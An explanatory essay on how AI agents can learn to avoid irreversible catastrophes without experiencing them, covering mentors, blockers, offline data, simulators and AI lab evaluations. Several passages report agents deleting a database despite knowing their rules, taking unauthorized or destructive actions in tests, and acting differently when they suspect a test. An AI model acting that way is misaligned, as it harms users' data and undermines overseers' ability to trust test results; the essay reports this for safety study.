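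Partial knowledge helps too. Suppose a sign in the corridor points to the right door 99% of the time. An agent that follows it loses 1% of T on average in either world, instead of 50% in the worse one. With three such signs whose errors are independent, following the majority reduces the loss to 0.03%. The loss is still proportional to T, so by the theorists' definition the agent has not learned its environment. But reading the signs before opening any door makes the agent far more likely to reach heaven.

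Real dangers often come with signs like these. A cliff looks different from a meadow, and a command that deletes files usually has a name that suggests it. The proofs do not establish how often an agent will meet two options that look equally good when one is fatal. That depends on the environment and on what the agent knows at the start.

Kosoy concludes that nobody can overcome the problem without prior knowledge, but does not consider this a severe requirement, because people already have the knowledge needed for any task they can accomplish. The difficulty is transferring it to the algorithm. One way is to let the agent consult a mentor. Plaut and colleagues describe other work that supplies the knowledge in advance, either by telling the learner exactly which actions are catastrophic or by giving it one policy known to be safe.

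### What caution costs

So far the agent has had to go through a door. Now suppose it can also stay in the corridor, where it earns half a point per step. If it stays forever, it never enters hell, but it also never finds out which door leads to heaven, because the corridor is the same in both worlds. In each world, it earns T/2 fewer points over T steps than it would have by going to heaven.

An agent that tosses a coin and goes through a door also loses T/2 on average, so regret does not distinguish between the two. It counts a point lost in hell the same as a point that the agent never tried to earn. The better choice in the worst case depends on what the corridor pays:

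| Corridor pays per step | Loss from staying | Average loss from tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1T | 0.5T |
| 0.5 | 0.5T | 0.5T |
| 0.1 | 0.9T | 0.5T |

In the last row, the coin has the lower regret even though it sends the agent to hell half the time. Developers who think hell is much worse than a missed opportunity have to express that in the rewards or forbid the risk separately.

Caution can become permanent even when trying again would sacrifice very little reward. Cohen and colleagues give an example with no trap, in which one action always gives a reward of ½. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially thinks it 50% likely that this action will never give a reward. At the first step, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability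 that the action will never give a reward rises to about 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so a Bayes-optimal agent gives up and would never find out if the action started giving rewards at step 150.

Staying in the corridor could still be a good first move if the agent could learn something there. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies controllers that must remain safe, except for a tiny permitted chance of error, under every model of the world that was plausible at the start. An action is a *commitment* if it leaves no safe way to continue under at least one of those models. The controller needs the evidence that justifies a commitment before making it, because anything it observes afterwards comes too late.

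In one of Saligrama's examples, a controller runs a device that may be healthy or worn. Running the device harder earns more, but heats it up if it is worn, and it can absorb only a limited amount of heat in total. Suppose full power earns 1 point per step and would use up a worn device's heat allowance in 100 steps. Over 10,000 steps, a healthy device could earn 10,000 points. A controller that must allow for the possibility that the device is worn can run it at only a tenth of full power, which earns 1,000 points.

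A noisy sensor could reveal which device the controller has, but it is more informative at higher power. Both heat and information grow with the square of the power, so the heat allowance also limits the total information, however the controller varies the power over time. If the sensor's noise is ten times as large as the signal at full power, the controller can collect at most 0.5 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). It needs about 18 nats to rule out a worn device with an error rate of 1 in 100 million.

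Under these conditions, Saligrama's theorem implies that every controller that keeps to this error rate loses at least 2,700 of the 10,000 points on a healthy device. A controller that never leaves the safe range loses 9,000. More time does not help, because the available information stays at 0.5 nats while the number of points a controller could earn keeps growing.

A controller can do much better when a safe action is also informative and can be repeated any number of times. In Saligrama's braking example, braking as hard as possible is both safe and informative, so the controller can keep testing until it has enough evidence to change its behavior. Its regret over T steps grows no faster than about √(T × log T), so its average regret per step goes to zero.

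## Can the knowledge of others take the place of the fatal mistake?

Often it can. Most people have never drunk bleach, because somebody warned them not to. An artificial learner can get similar help from a person who watches it or answers its questions, or from records of what happened to others. In either case, somebody must already know which action is right, or at least which one is safe.

### A person who blocks bad actions

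The Atari agents that kept returning to penalized disasters were a comparison group. Saunders and colleagues were mainly testing a method in which a person sees each frame and the agent's proposed action, and can replace a disastrous action with a safe one before it reaches the game. The agent is still penalized for the action it proposed, so it can learn to avoid such actions without carrying them out.

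Nobody can watch 100 million frames, so the researchers trained a neural network, which they called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The person watched for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then took over permanently, which also protected the agent from the effects of its own forgetting.

The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong, or in Space Invaders, where a catastrophe meant shooting their own defensive barriers. The Pong Blocker even kept out an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

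Road Runner was harder partly because the agent could gain by dying. A death at the right moment let it replay part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, a position unlike those in the Blocker's training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

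In all three games, the agent could avoid the catastrophe at the last moment, for example by moving the Pong paddle up. The person only had to notice that a catastrophe was imminent, which took no skill at the game. Saunders and colleagues deliberately left out catastrophes with earlier causes. When an agent loses a point in Pong, it may have made the decisive error hundreds of frames earlier, and by the time the loss is obvious, no move can prevent it. To block that error, the person would have to know the game well enough to foresee where the move would lead. The experiment so far provides no evidence that blocking works for decisions whose harm appears much later.

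Saunders and colleagues also estimated the cost in human labor:

time = seconds per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × attempts needed to train the Blocker

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to stay out of the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. If it had attempted them that rarely from the start, collecting 120 attempts would have taken 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers expected the work to take at least a year. Rare disasters are hard to learn from with this method too, because the Blocker needs examples of the agent attempting them.

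A person has less work to do if they step in only after something has gone wrong. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues trained simulated robots to call for a person when they seemed to be stuck, for instance after pushing an object off a table. The person put things back and helped identify when the situation had become irreversible. Because every state after that point is irreversible too, the algorithm can find it by repeatedly halving the recording, which takes about 14 questions to the person for 10,000 steps. On some tasks the robots needed only about 100 interventions in 3 million steps. But the method works only if the person can undo the mistake.

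### Asking before acting

If nobody can undo the damage, the agent has to ask beforehand. Plaut and colleagues designed an algorithm that does this whenever a situation is unfamiliar. At each step:

1. The agent observes its state, and its current policy proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the most similar earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is further away than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and stores the answer.
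4. If it is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks at random moments and uses those answers to improve its policy.

Suppose a robot carries loads and must either cross an old bridge or take a longer route. Its state is the weight of the load, and the threshold is 5 kg. The mentor has told it to cross with 40 kg and to take the longer route with 60 kg. With 43 kg, the policy proposes crossing. The nearest load for which the mentor chose crossing is 3 kg away, so the robot crosses. With 57 kg, the policy again proposes crossing. The mentor's answer for 60 kg is nearest, but it was to take the longer route, so it doesn't support crossing. The nearest answer that does is the one for 40 kg, which is 17 kg away, so the robot asks the mentor.

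The method assumes *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor chose in one state is probably also safe in a similar state. More exactly, it assumes that copying the mentor's choice from another state, instead of taking the action the mentor would choose now, adds at most L × the distance between the two states to the probability of catastrophe, where L is a fixed number. If L is 0.001 per kilogram and the states differ by 3 kg, copying adds at most 0.3 percentage points.

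A bridge that holds 59 kg and collapses at 60 kg would violate this assumption for any small L. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They reply that spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are then not similar, and that a better description of the state would place them far apart. That is true, but the agent's measure of similarity can reflect the jump only if someone already knows about it or the agent has learned of it. The agent must measure these distances perfectly, though it does not need to know L. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

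### How the guarantee weakens

Suppose the agent runs for T steps and n numbers describe each state. Plaut and colleagues prove that its regret and the number of questions it asks both grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The exponent is below 1, so over time the agent does almost as well as the mentor and asks on a shrinking share of steps. This holds even if the environment contains traps and nobody resets it.

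The exponent comes from balancing questions against risk. The algorithm sets the threshold at T^(−1/(n+1)) and asks roughly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) random questions. With that many questions, its policy disagrees with the mentor only about T^(1/(2n+2)) times. The threshold limits the risk added by each disagreement to about T^(−2/(2n+2)), so together they add about T^(−1/(2n+2)) to the probability of catastrophe. One catastrophe can lose up to T points, so multiplying this added probability by T gives the bound on regret.

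The exponent is 3/4 for n = 1 and 21/22 for n = 10. The table shows how large the bound on questions would be if the omitted constants were 1.

| | n = 1 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in a million steps | 32,000 (3.2%) | 534,000 (53%) |
| Questions in a billion steps | 5.6 million (0.56%) | 390 million (39%) |
| Steps until the agent asks on 1% of them | 10⁸ | 10⁴⁴ |

At one decision per second, 10⁸ steps take about three years, while 10⁴⁴ steps would take far longer than the age of the universe. The number of questions grows so quickly because the agent needs an answer near every state it might enter. If each dimension is divided into ten parts, one dimension gives ten regions to ask about and ten dimensions give ten billion. A camera image has many thousands of dimensions, so the guarantee has little practical use unless the agent can summarize its situation in a few numbers. Plaut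 and colleagues think giving the agent recorded data at the start could reduce the number of questions considerably.

### What the mentor has to know

This guarantee compares the agent only with its mentor. If the mentor enters a trap, an agent that follows it incurs no regret. Kosoy proves that the agent approaches the best possible policy, which is a stronger result but requires stronger assumptions.

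Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how its advisor behaves. It picks one at random, favoring the more probable ones, and for a while follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses that are still plausible. If the advisor would never take that action under one of them, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent lets the advisor decide. The advisor must never enter a trap, and must choose the best action with at least some small probability. An advisor who chooses the best action one time in a hundred, and safe but mediocre actions otherwise, could therefore train an agent to outperform the advisor.

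| | Plaut and colleagues | Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | Infinitely many | A finite number |
| What the agent has at the start | A set of possible mentor policies and a way to measure similarity | A finite list of hypotheses, one of them true |
| What the mentor must do | Follow one of those policies, good or bad | Avoid every trap and sometimes act optimally |
| What the agent approaches | The mentor's performance | The best possible performance |

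The mentor's behavior must also follow a pattern simple enough to learn. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) imagine a line divided into many short sections. A separate coin toss decides the right action in each section, so an answer in one gives no information about the others. If an agent asks for help less and less often, it ends up guessing in most sections and is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would never cause one. To avoid this, it would have to ask on a fixed share of steps forever.

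In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use a different warning sign. Their agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or lower. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough, because 1 − 1,000 × 0.002 = −1. The agent can never rule out that a new kind of event will bring this punishment, so novelty lowers its expected value.

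Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the agent acting on its own will never cause a given event before a mentor has caused it. The required L doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event, so the protection works best for events with a short description. The mentor only has to know one safe action, whereas the person in the Atari experiment had to recognize every dangerous one. However, no computer can run the agent exactly as defined, and practical versions have not yet been built.

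### Whether AI agents ask

An agent that can ask for help may not ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested this with programming and database tasks that lacked necessary information or contained contradictions. With complete information, language-model agents solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide when to ask a human, they solved 4% to 24%. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models also differ widely in how sure they need to be before acting alone. The thresholds of two sizes of GPT-5 were 38 percentage points apart, and neither size nor design predicted a model's threshold.

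In both studies, training improved these decisions. Developers can use ordinary trial and error to train a model to ask, because failing to ask during an exercise does no lasting harm. But they cannot use this method to check that the model will still ask in a real emergency that looks different from the exercises.

### Learning from recorded choices

Records can be copied to any number of learners, whereas a mentor has to be available at the right moment. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded situations, actions and results, without letting the learner try anything. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as learning from the mistakes of others. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a hospital, which cannot run new experiments on past patients but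 can use their medical records.

The main requirement is *coverage*, meaning that the records must contain the actions the learner must judge. Suppose a hospital has treated 1,000 similar patients, 990 with drug A and 10 with drug B, and the best policy is always to give B. That policy gives B 100 times as often as the hospital did. Theorists call the largest such ratio, over all situations and actions, the *concentrability coefficient*. The number of records sufficient to find a good policy grows in proportion to it.

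If no patient ever received B, the coefficient is infinite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues that no algorithm can then guarantee better results than the doctors got. More records of drug A would not change this.

When the records contain few examples of an action, learning algorithms usually lower its score to allow for the uncertainty. One simple rule subtracts 1/√N from an action's success rate, where N is the number of times it appears in the records. If treatment A cured 70% of 990 patients, it scores 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.67. If treatment B cured 90% of 10 patients, it scores 0.90 − 0.32 = 0.58, so the algorithm chooses A. With the same cure rate in 100 patients, B would score 0.80 and the algorithm would choose it instead. An action that nobody has tried gets the lowest score.

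Pessimism lets a learner avoid a fatal action even if the records contain no deaths. For example, a learner that stays close to the behavior recorded in a million hours of careful driving does not need a recorded crash. But it will also avoid an untried cure, because it cannot tell the cure from an untried poison using the records. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that records covering only one policy are not enough to verify that the policy is the best. Verification essentially requires records covering every policy, a condition that *A Tutorial* (2025) calls difficult to satisfy. If some actions are fatal, somebody would have had to try each of them to produce those records.

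Staying close to recorded behavior is also difficult. Good drivers rarely get close to a ditch, so recordings of them contain few examples of steering away from one. A learner that drifts slightly off course soon reaches situations that the recordings do not cover. Saunders and colleagues therefore considered human demonstrations a good starting point but insufficient alone. They also warned that later reinforcement learning could introduce catastrophic behavior absent from the demonstrations.

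### The choice that nobody made

A record contains only the result of the choice somebody made. In October 1962, President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of Cuba instead of an air strike on the Soviet missiles there, and the crisis ended without a war. Nobody can observe what an air strike would have caused. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes answering such "what if" questions as the core of learning from recorded data.

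Doctors can partly answer them by comparing patients who received different drugs. But the comparison misleads if an unrecorded factor influenced both the choice and the result, which statisticians call *confounding*. Suppose doctors give drug B mainly to severely ill patients:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among severe cases | 50 of 100 (50%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Deaths among mild cases | 80 of 800 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
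| Deaths among all patients | 130 of 900 (14%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

B is better for both groups, but a learner that sees only the bottom row will conclude that B is more than twice as deadly. If the hospital did not record how ill the patients were, a million more such records would not correct the error. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) discusses this problem of unobserved factors. A learner that chooses its own actions during training mostly avoids the problem, because the unrecorded factor does not influence its choices. But to learn about a fatal action this way, it has to take the action and risk the fatal outcome.

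*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes evaluating a policy by the worst result compatible with the data. The data show what follows from the action the demonstrator took, but leave open many different results for the alternatives. Using the worst one gives a safe lower estimate, but does not reveal which result would actually occur. For the Cuban crisis, the possible results would include both peace and nuclear war.

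### Accident reports and written warnings

A good accident report explains what caused the accident, and that explanation can apply to cases the records do not cover. In 1954, two Comet jet airliners broke up in flight. British investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked from fatigue. Engineers could apply that finding to aircraft that had never crashed, including ones not yet designed. But the investigators needed a spare fuselage they could destroy, as well as the crash records, to reach it.

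Collections of accident reports usually leave out the occasions when the same action did no harm. Ten reports of fatal crashes after pilots took off with ice on the wings show that this can kill. To estimate how often it does, we would also need to know how many pilots did it and landed safely.

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including accident reports, safety manuals, histories of wars and accounts of failed coups. A model can therefore learn that mixing bleach with ammonia produces a poisonous gas without causing an accident. This is probably the largest transfer of human experience to a machine so far, and it gives a model much better starting beliefs than the agent in the two-door corridor had. Models could also learn something about one-off strategic moves from this writing, though mostly about those humans make against each other.

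A model can know about a danger and still fail to act on that knowledge. After deleting PocketOS's database, the agent could describe its rules and wrote that it had violated every principle it had been given. A warning in a text also has no direct connection to a reward, so further training has to turn it into a habit.

Records can also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents records of earlier tasks that used a software interface, then tested them after the interface had changed. Without records, agents checked the documentation in every run where only the documentation listed the required fields, and in 70% of runs where the meaning of a number had changed. With records, valid or outdated, they did so in at most 6% of runs. They copied the earlier command instead, although a single search would have found the correct one.

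Repetition does not make a lesson correct either. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an agent that had learned the same rule from many earlier tasks: when reading a list page by page, stop at the first page that is not full. The agent assumed that a full page held 20 items, but the system delivered 5 at a time, so the agent stopped after the first page. The researchers noticed because the agent failed a task it had previously completed, and they rewrote the rule by hand. If a mistaken rule concerns an irreversible action, correcting it after the first failure may be too late.

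### When nobody knows the answer

All these methods pass on knowledge that somebody already has. Suppose the agent in the corridor can ask a mentor who has never been through either door. The mentor tosses a coin, the agent follows, and half the time they end up in hell. The agent has no regret relative to this mentor. Kosoy's theorem does not apply, because it requires an advisor who never enters a trap.

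The agent can also try to manage without a mentor. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that it may be impractical to give every AI system a human supervisor. They study an agent that may decline to act without penalty and that starts with a policy known to work in familiar situations. The agent acts when a situation is familiar enough that a mistake would be tolerable, and learns from the results. They prove that this works if the situations keep coming from the same source. But if every situation is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee good results, because the agent learns nothing by declining to act, and acting could be catastrophic.

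A mentor may also be unable to judge a plan better than any the mentor could devise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake, but it turned out to be one of the best moves of the match. A mentor with a veto might well have blocked it. In Go, people could find out who was right by letting the game continue, but mentors cannot test a plan this way if its failure would be permanent. They must either reject plans they do not understand, and lose the good ones, or accept some of them on trust.

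Ebtekar and Cohen concede that if an outcome requires superhuman performance that no mentor can achieve, their agent will not achieve it either. They suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that these are safe. The mentor could then be another AI system, and somebody would have to prove that it is safe in situations no human has ever dealt with.

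## Can an agent practise the event in a simulation?

A simulator can test a plan that no mentor understands. AlphaGo played millions of games against itself, and nobody had to judge its moves because the rules of Go determine the winner. If people know the rules that govern an event, an agent can simulate it any number of times, even if nobody knows the best way to act.

In a simulation, all four requirements for trial-and-error learning can hold for an outcome that would be irreversible in reality. The program produces the disaster, scores it, resets and starts again. What the agent learns is useful only if the real event would happen the same way as the simulated one.

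### Making a rare event common

Take the earlier example of an action that earns 1 point and has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million, and suppose the disaster is a car crash. An agent needs about 100 million ordinary episodes to estimate the action's value with a standard error of 1 point. A developer who controls a simulator can make the crash happen one time in ten and correct for the exaggeration afterward. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. It gives each result a weight:

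weight = true probability ÷ probability in the simulation

A simulated crash gets a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.00001, and an episode without a crash gets 0.999999 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. A typical run of 1,000 simulated episodes then looks like this:

| | Episodes | Points each | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 100 | −10,000,000 | 0.00001 | −10,000 |
| No crash | 900 | +1 | 1.11 | +1,000 |

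The weighted total is −9,000, or −9 per episode, which is the true value. The standard error is about 1 point, so a thousand simulated episodes estimate the value as precisely as 100 million ordinary ones.

The weights can also change the decision. If the penalty for a crash is only 100,000 points, the action gains 0.9 points on average and the agent should take it. Without the weights, the agent would lose about 10,000 points per simulated episode on average and would learn to avoid the action.

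Importance sampling cannot estimate the one-in-a-million probability of a crash, because the developer has to supply that probability to calculate the weight. If the true probability is one in 100,000, the action is worth −99, but the simulated episodes look the same.

Developers can sometimes work out a rare event's probability from those of more common events. Suppose a crash requires black ice and a sudden stop by the car in front, and each occurs on one drive in 1,000. If they are independent, both occur on one drive in a million. Ordinary driving records are enough to measure how often each occurs, even if no car has ever encountered both. A simulator that produces each independently on 31.6% of drives produces both on 10%. But if ice makes sudden stops more common, the true risk is higher than one in a million, and the weights used to correct for the simulator's higher rate are too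 small.

### Searching for an agent's failures

Often the developer does not know which conditions lead to a failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained a neural network to predict these conditions. One of their agents had to keep a simulated human body standing, and after about 300,000 training episodes it fell only once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the agent's entire training.

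One fall in 110,000 episodes gives a predictor almost nothing to learn from, so the researchers used falls recorded earlier in the agent's training, when it fell more often. The predictor learned from these which starting poses were difficult. To find a fall, the software drew many random poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. The researchers did the same with a simulated car that could hit a wall.

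| Episodes needed | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| To find one fall | 110,000 | 33 |
| To find one car crash | 1,000 | 5 |
| To estimate the fall rate to within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| To estimate the crash rate to within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 |

The first two rows give the median of five agents, and the last two require 95% confidence. Estimating a failure rate takes more episodes than searching for a failure, because the estimate requires a sample of all the ways to fail, while a search can stop at the first. To estimate the rate, the researchers used importance sampling, oversampling each starting condition in proportion to the square root of its predicted failure risk. This gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are right. For example, a starting pose with a 4% predicted risk is oversampled twice as heavily as one with a 1% risk,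 and each result from it gets half the weight.

Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting poses that had caused falls during training. This found no failures in one agent, which had learned to handle those poses but still fell from others.

The predictor has a similar weakness, since it misses any failure that looks nothing like those of earlier versions. This could matter a lot for disasters that take skill to cause, because an agent too weak to carry out complicated sabotage leaves no examples that would help predict sabotage by its successor.

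### Driving through scenes that nobody recorded

Some road situations are so rare that a whole fleet of cars may never record one. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model to simulate them. A *world model* predicts the results of an action, so an agent can try the action without taking it in the real world.

Most self-driving car companies train such simulators only on their own recorded drives. Waymo started from Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind had trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Further training taught it to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The scenes Waymo has shown include a tornado, an elephant, a tumbleweed the size of a car, and a flooded street with floating furniture. The system can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have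 recorded, so Waymo's driving software can practise on unusual events that other people have filmed.

Engineers can also take a recorded drive and change what the car did. If the car gave way to another vehicle, they can simulate what would have happened if it had gone ahead. Driving records alone cannot show this, and the simulation's accuracy depends on how well the model predicts the other driver's reaction.

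A generated scene can look right and still be wrong in ways that affect how a car should drive. Videos of tornadoes show flying debris, but they do not directly show how hard the wind would push a car sideways. The elephant is probably less of a problem, because stopping well short of a large animal is sensible whatever it does next. Waymo's announcement includes no measurements of how closely the generated scenes match real ones.

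Simulating a type of hazard also does not guarantee that the car can handle every version of it. For example, a simulated flood on a quiet street might not have revealed the problem with flooded lanes on faster roads that led to Waymo's 2026 recall.

### Disposable computers for coding agents

A coding agent can practise with the real software instead of an imitation. The developer runs the agent in a *container*, an isolated environment that a computer can quickly create and discard. If the agent deletes a database in a practice container, the developer opens a fresh copy of the container and the agent tries again. OpenAI ran each of its original Codex agents in a separate cloud container, loaded with the user's code and without internet access.

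OpenAI measured the effect of practising with conflicting edits by testing how well its Codex models preserved a user's changes and avoided destructive actions. The first four scores below come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), and the last comes from OwnYourAI, a secondary source.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
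| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the practice, because the models also differed in other ways. With GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI added instructions to its command-line tool so that the model would discuss conflicting edits with the user.

The trend did not continue with every later model. When OpenAI simulated the use of GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company, the rate of destructive behavior was 0.019%, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5, according to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026). The simulation gave a correct warning, since users began losing files soon after Sol's release.

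OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, to be careful with consequential actions. It then tested the model in imitations of workplace software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and confusing permissions. Every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a written policy telling the model when to ask the user for approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these rates:

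| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol with policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The written policy alone reduced Sol's destructive actions in this test to zero. OpenAI cautions that a model with no failures in its tests may not be reliable in other settings.

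For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a different design in April 2026, in which a second language model made up the results of the agent's commands, so no real container was needed. The agent took over a half-finished job that was hard to complete without side effects, with little time and nobody to ask. It acted destructively in 0.3% of cases and gave up too easily in another 0.5%. The second figure matters because an agent could avoid all destructive actions by refusing every job.

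Anthropic also collected real work sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission. It cut each session off just before that step and let models continue from there. Starting so close to a rare event makes it common. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Claude Opus 4.6, though the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used. Even from these starting points, both models acted destructively less than half the time. Converting such a figure into a rate for ordinary use requires knowing how often ordinary sessions reach that point.

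Later Claude models still have the problem. Anthropic found that reckless and destructive actions were much less common in Claude Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7, but in June 2026 it reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took such actions to achieve a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that the model was aware it was crossing a line.

Practice in artificial settings may have a cost of its own. When Anthropic investigated a series of cybersecurity incidents, it found that Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. An agent that has mostly worked where nothing has lasting consequences might well make this mistake, though it could have other causes. (The reverse also happens, when a model suspects that it is in a test and behaves differently.)

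### World models for language-model agents

An agent can practise on a copy of a program in a container, but a bank, a laboratory or a customer can't be copied this way. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that language-model agents should practise work with these mostly in learned world models. Such agents have done best in mathematics and programming, where an attempt uses few resources, and Yang attributes their slower progress elsewhere to the cost of acting.

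Yang's world model has one part that predicts the next state, one that predicts the reward, and one that generates realistic tasks. The agent learns mostly inside this model. It occasionally acts in the real world, and the results improve both the agent and the model. For example, an agent could practise on a generated copy of a bank's website where payments don't move any money.

A world model can also help when real results arrive late, because it can supply a predicted reward immediately. In large training systems, the policy keeps changing while copies of the agent wait for the results of their actions, so a late result reflects choices made by an old policy. The usual correction is again an importance weight, the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. If each update makes an action 10% more likely, the weight is 1.1 after one update and about 117 after 50.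 A few results with such large weights can dominate the training. The common remedy is to cap the weights, but this can leave the agent learning nothing from those results.

A simulation's predictions usually come from records of real actions and their results. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a way to make an agent its own world model. The agent predicts the result of its action and earns a reward if the prediction is close in meaning to what happened. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, this raised a small model's success rate from 13.0% to 32.6%, although the training never used information about whether a task had succeeded. Adding ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for reinforcement learning alone.

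This training gets a signal from every step, not just the end of an episode. But each signal comes from comparing a prediction with a real result, so the training cannot directly correct a prediction about a step that nobody has taken.

Errors also build up over a long sequence. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and one error spoils everything after it, its chance of getting 20 steps right is only 36%. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, tested how well three language models could predict the behavior of websites and desktop programs:

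| | Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the true next state out of two | 77% | 81% | 86% |
| Planned a whole procedure correctly | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| Planned it correctly with tutorials | 90% | 85% | 95% |

The first two rows are not directly comparable, since guessing would score 50% in the first but much less in the second. The result in the third row may partly reflect access to the answers, because the researchers also took the correct procedures from tutorials. But the tutorials helped with real tasks too. An agent that used them to simulate its options did up to 23.4% better than the comparison methods on OSWorld, a test of desktop work, and up to 16.3% better on WebArena, a test of website tasks. An agent facing an event without precedent would have no tutorial on that event to use.

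An agent may also fail to benefit from correct predictions. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models try out actions in a simulator before taking them. In four sets of game, navigation and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. Six of the models still did worse on average with it than without it, one did equally well, and two improved slightly. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator on almost every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it on 21% of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%.

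The models often simulated repeatedly without making progress, and requiring them to simulate before every action made the results even worse. In four further tests with questions about images and a video model as the simulator, access to the simulator made almost no difference, and GPT-5 never used it.

GPT-5 improved in two games where one wrong move can be final, although its average does not show this. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% in FrozenLake, where the player can fall through the ice, and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner can never come out. Other models did not show this pattern, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's success rate fell by 16 percentage points in FrozenLake. Companies have since released much stronger models, which may use a simulator better. Qian and colleagues also suggest training agents to decide when to simulate.

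### When there is nothing to compare the simulation with

Developers normally check a simulator's accuracy by comparing it with real events. Waymo can simulate a braking maneuver and then perform it on a test track. OpenAI can compare its simulated deletion rate with what users report. Yang calls real-world performance the gold standard for a world model and concedes that rare, high-stakes failures remain difficult to model. Developers cannot compare a simulation with an event that has never happened, and if the event can happen only once, the comparison comes too late to correct the simulator for it.

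Even if a simulator predicts the outcome of most plans correctly, most of the plans that succeed in it can fail in reality. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 plans, of which 10 would really work. All 10 succeed in the simulator, but so do 2% of the other 990, or about 20. About two thirds of the plans that succeed in the simulator would therefore fail in reality. If the task were repeatable, the developer could try all 30 in reality and keep the ones that work, but for a unique event the agent has to pick one, with about a one in three chance of success. More training in the simulator does not improve those odds, because the 20 bad plans earn the same reward as the 10 good ones.

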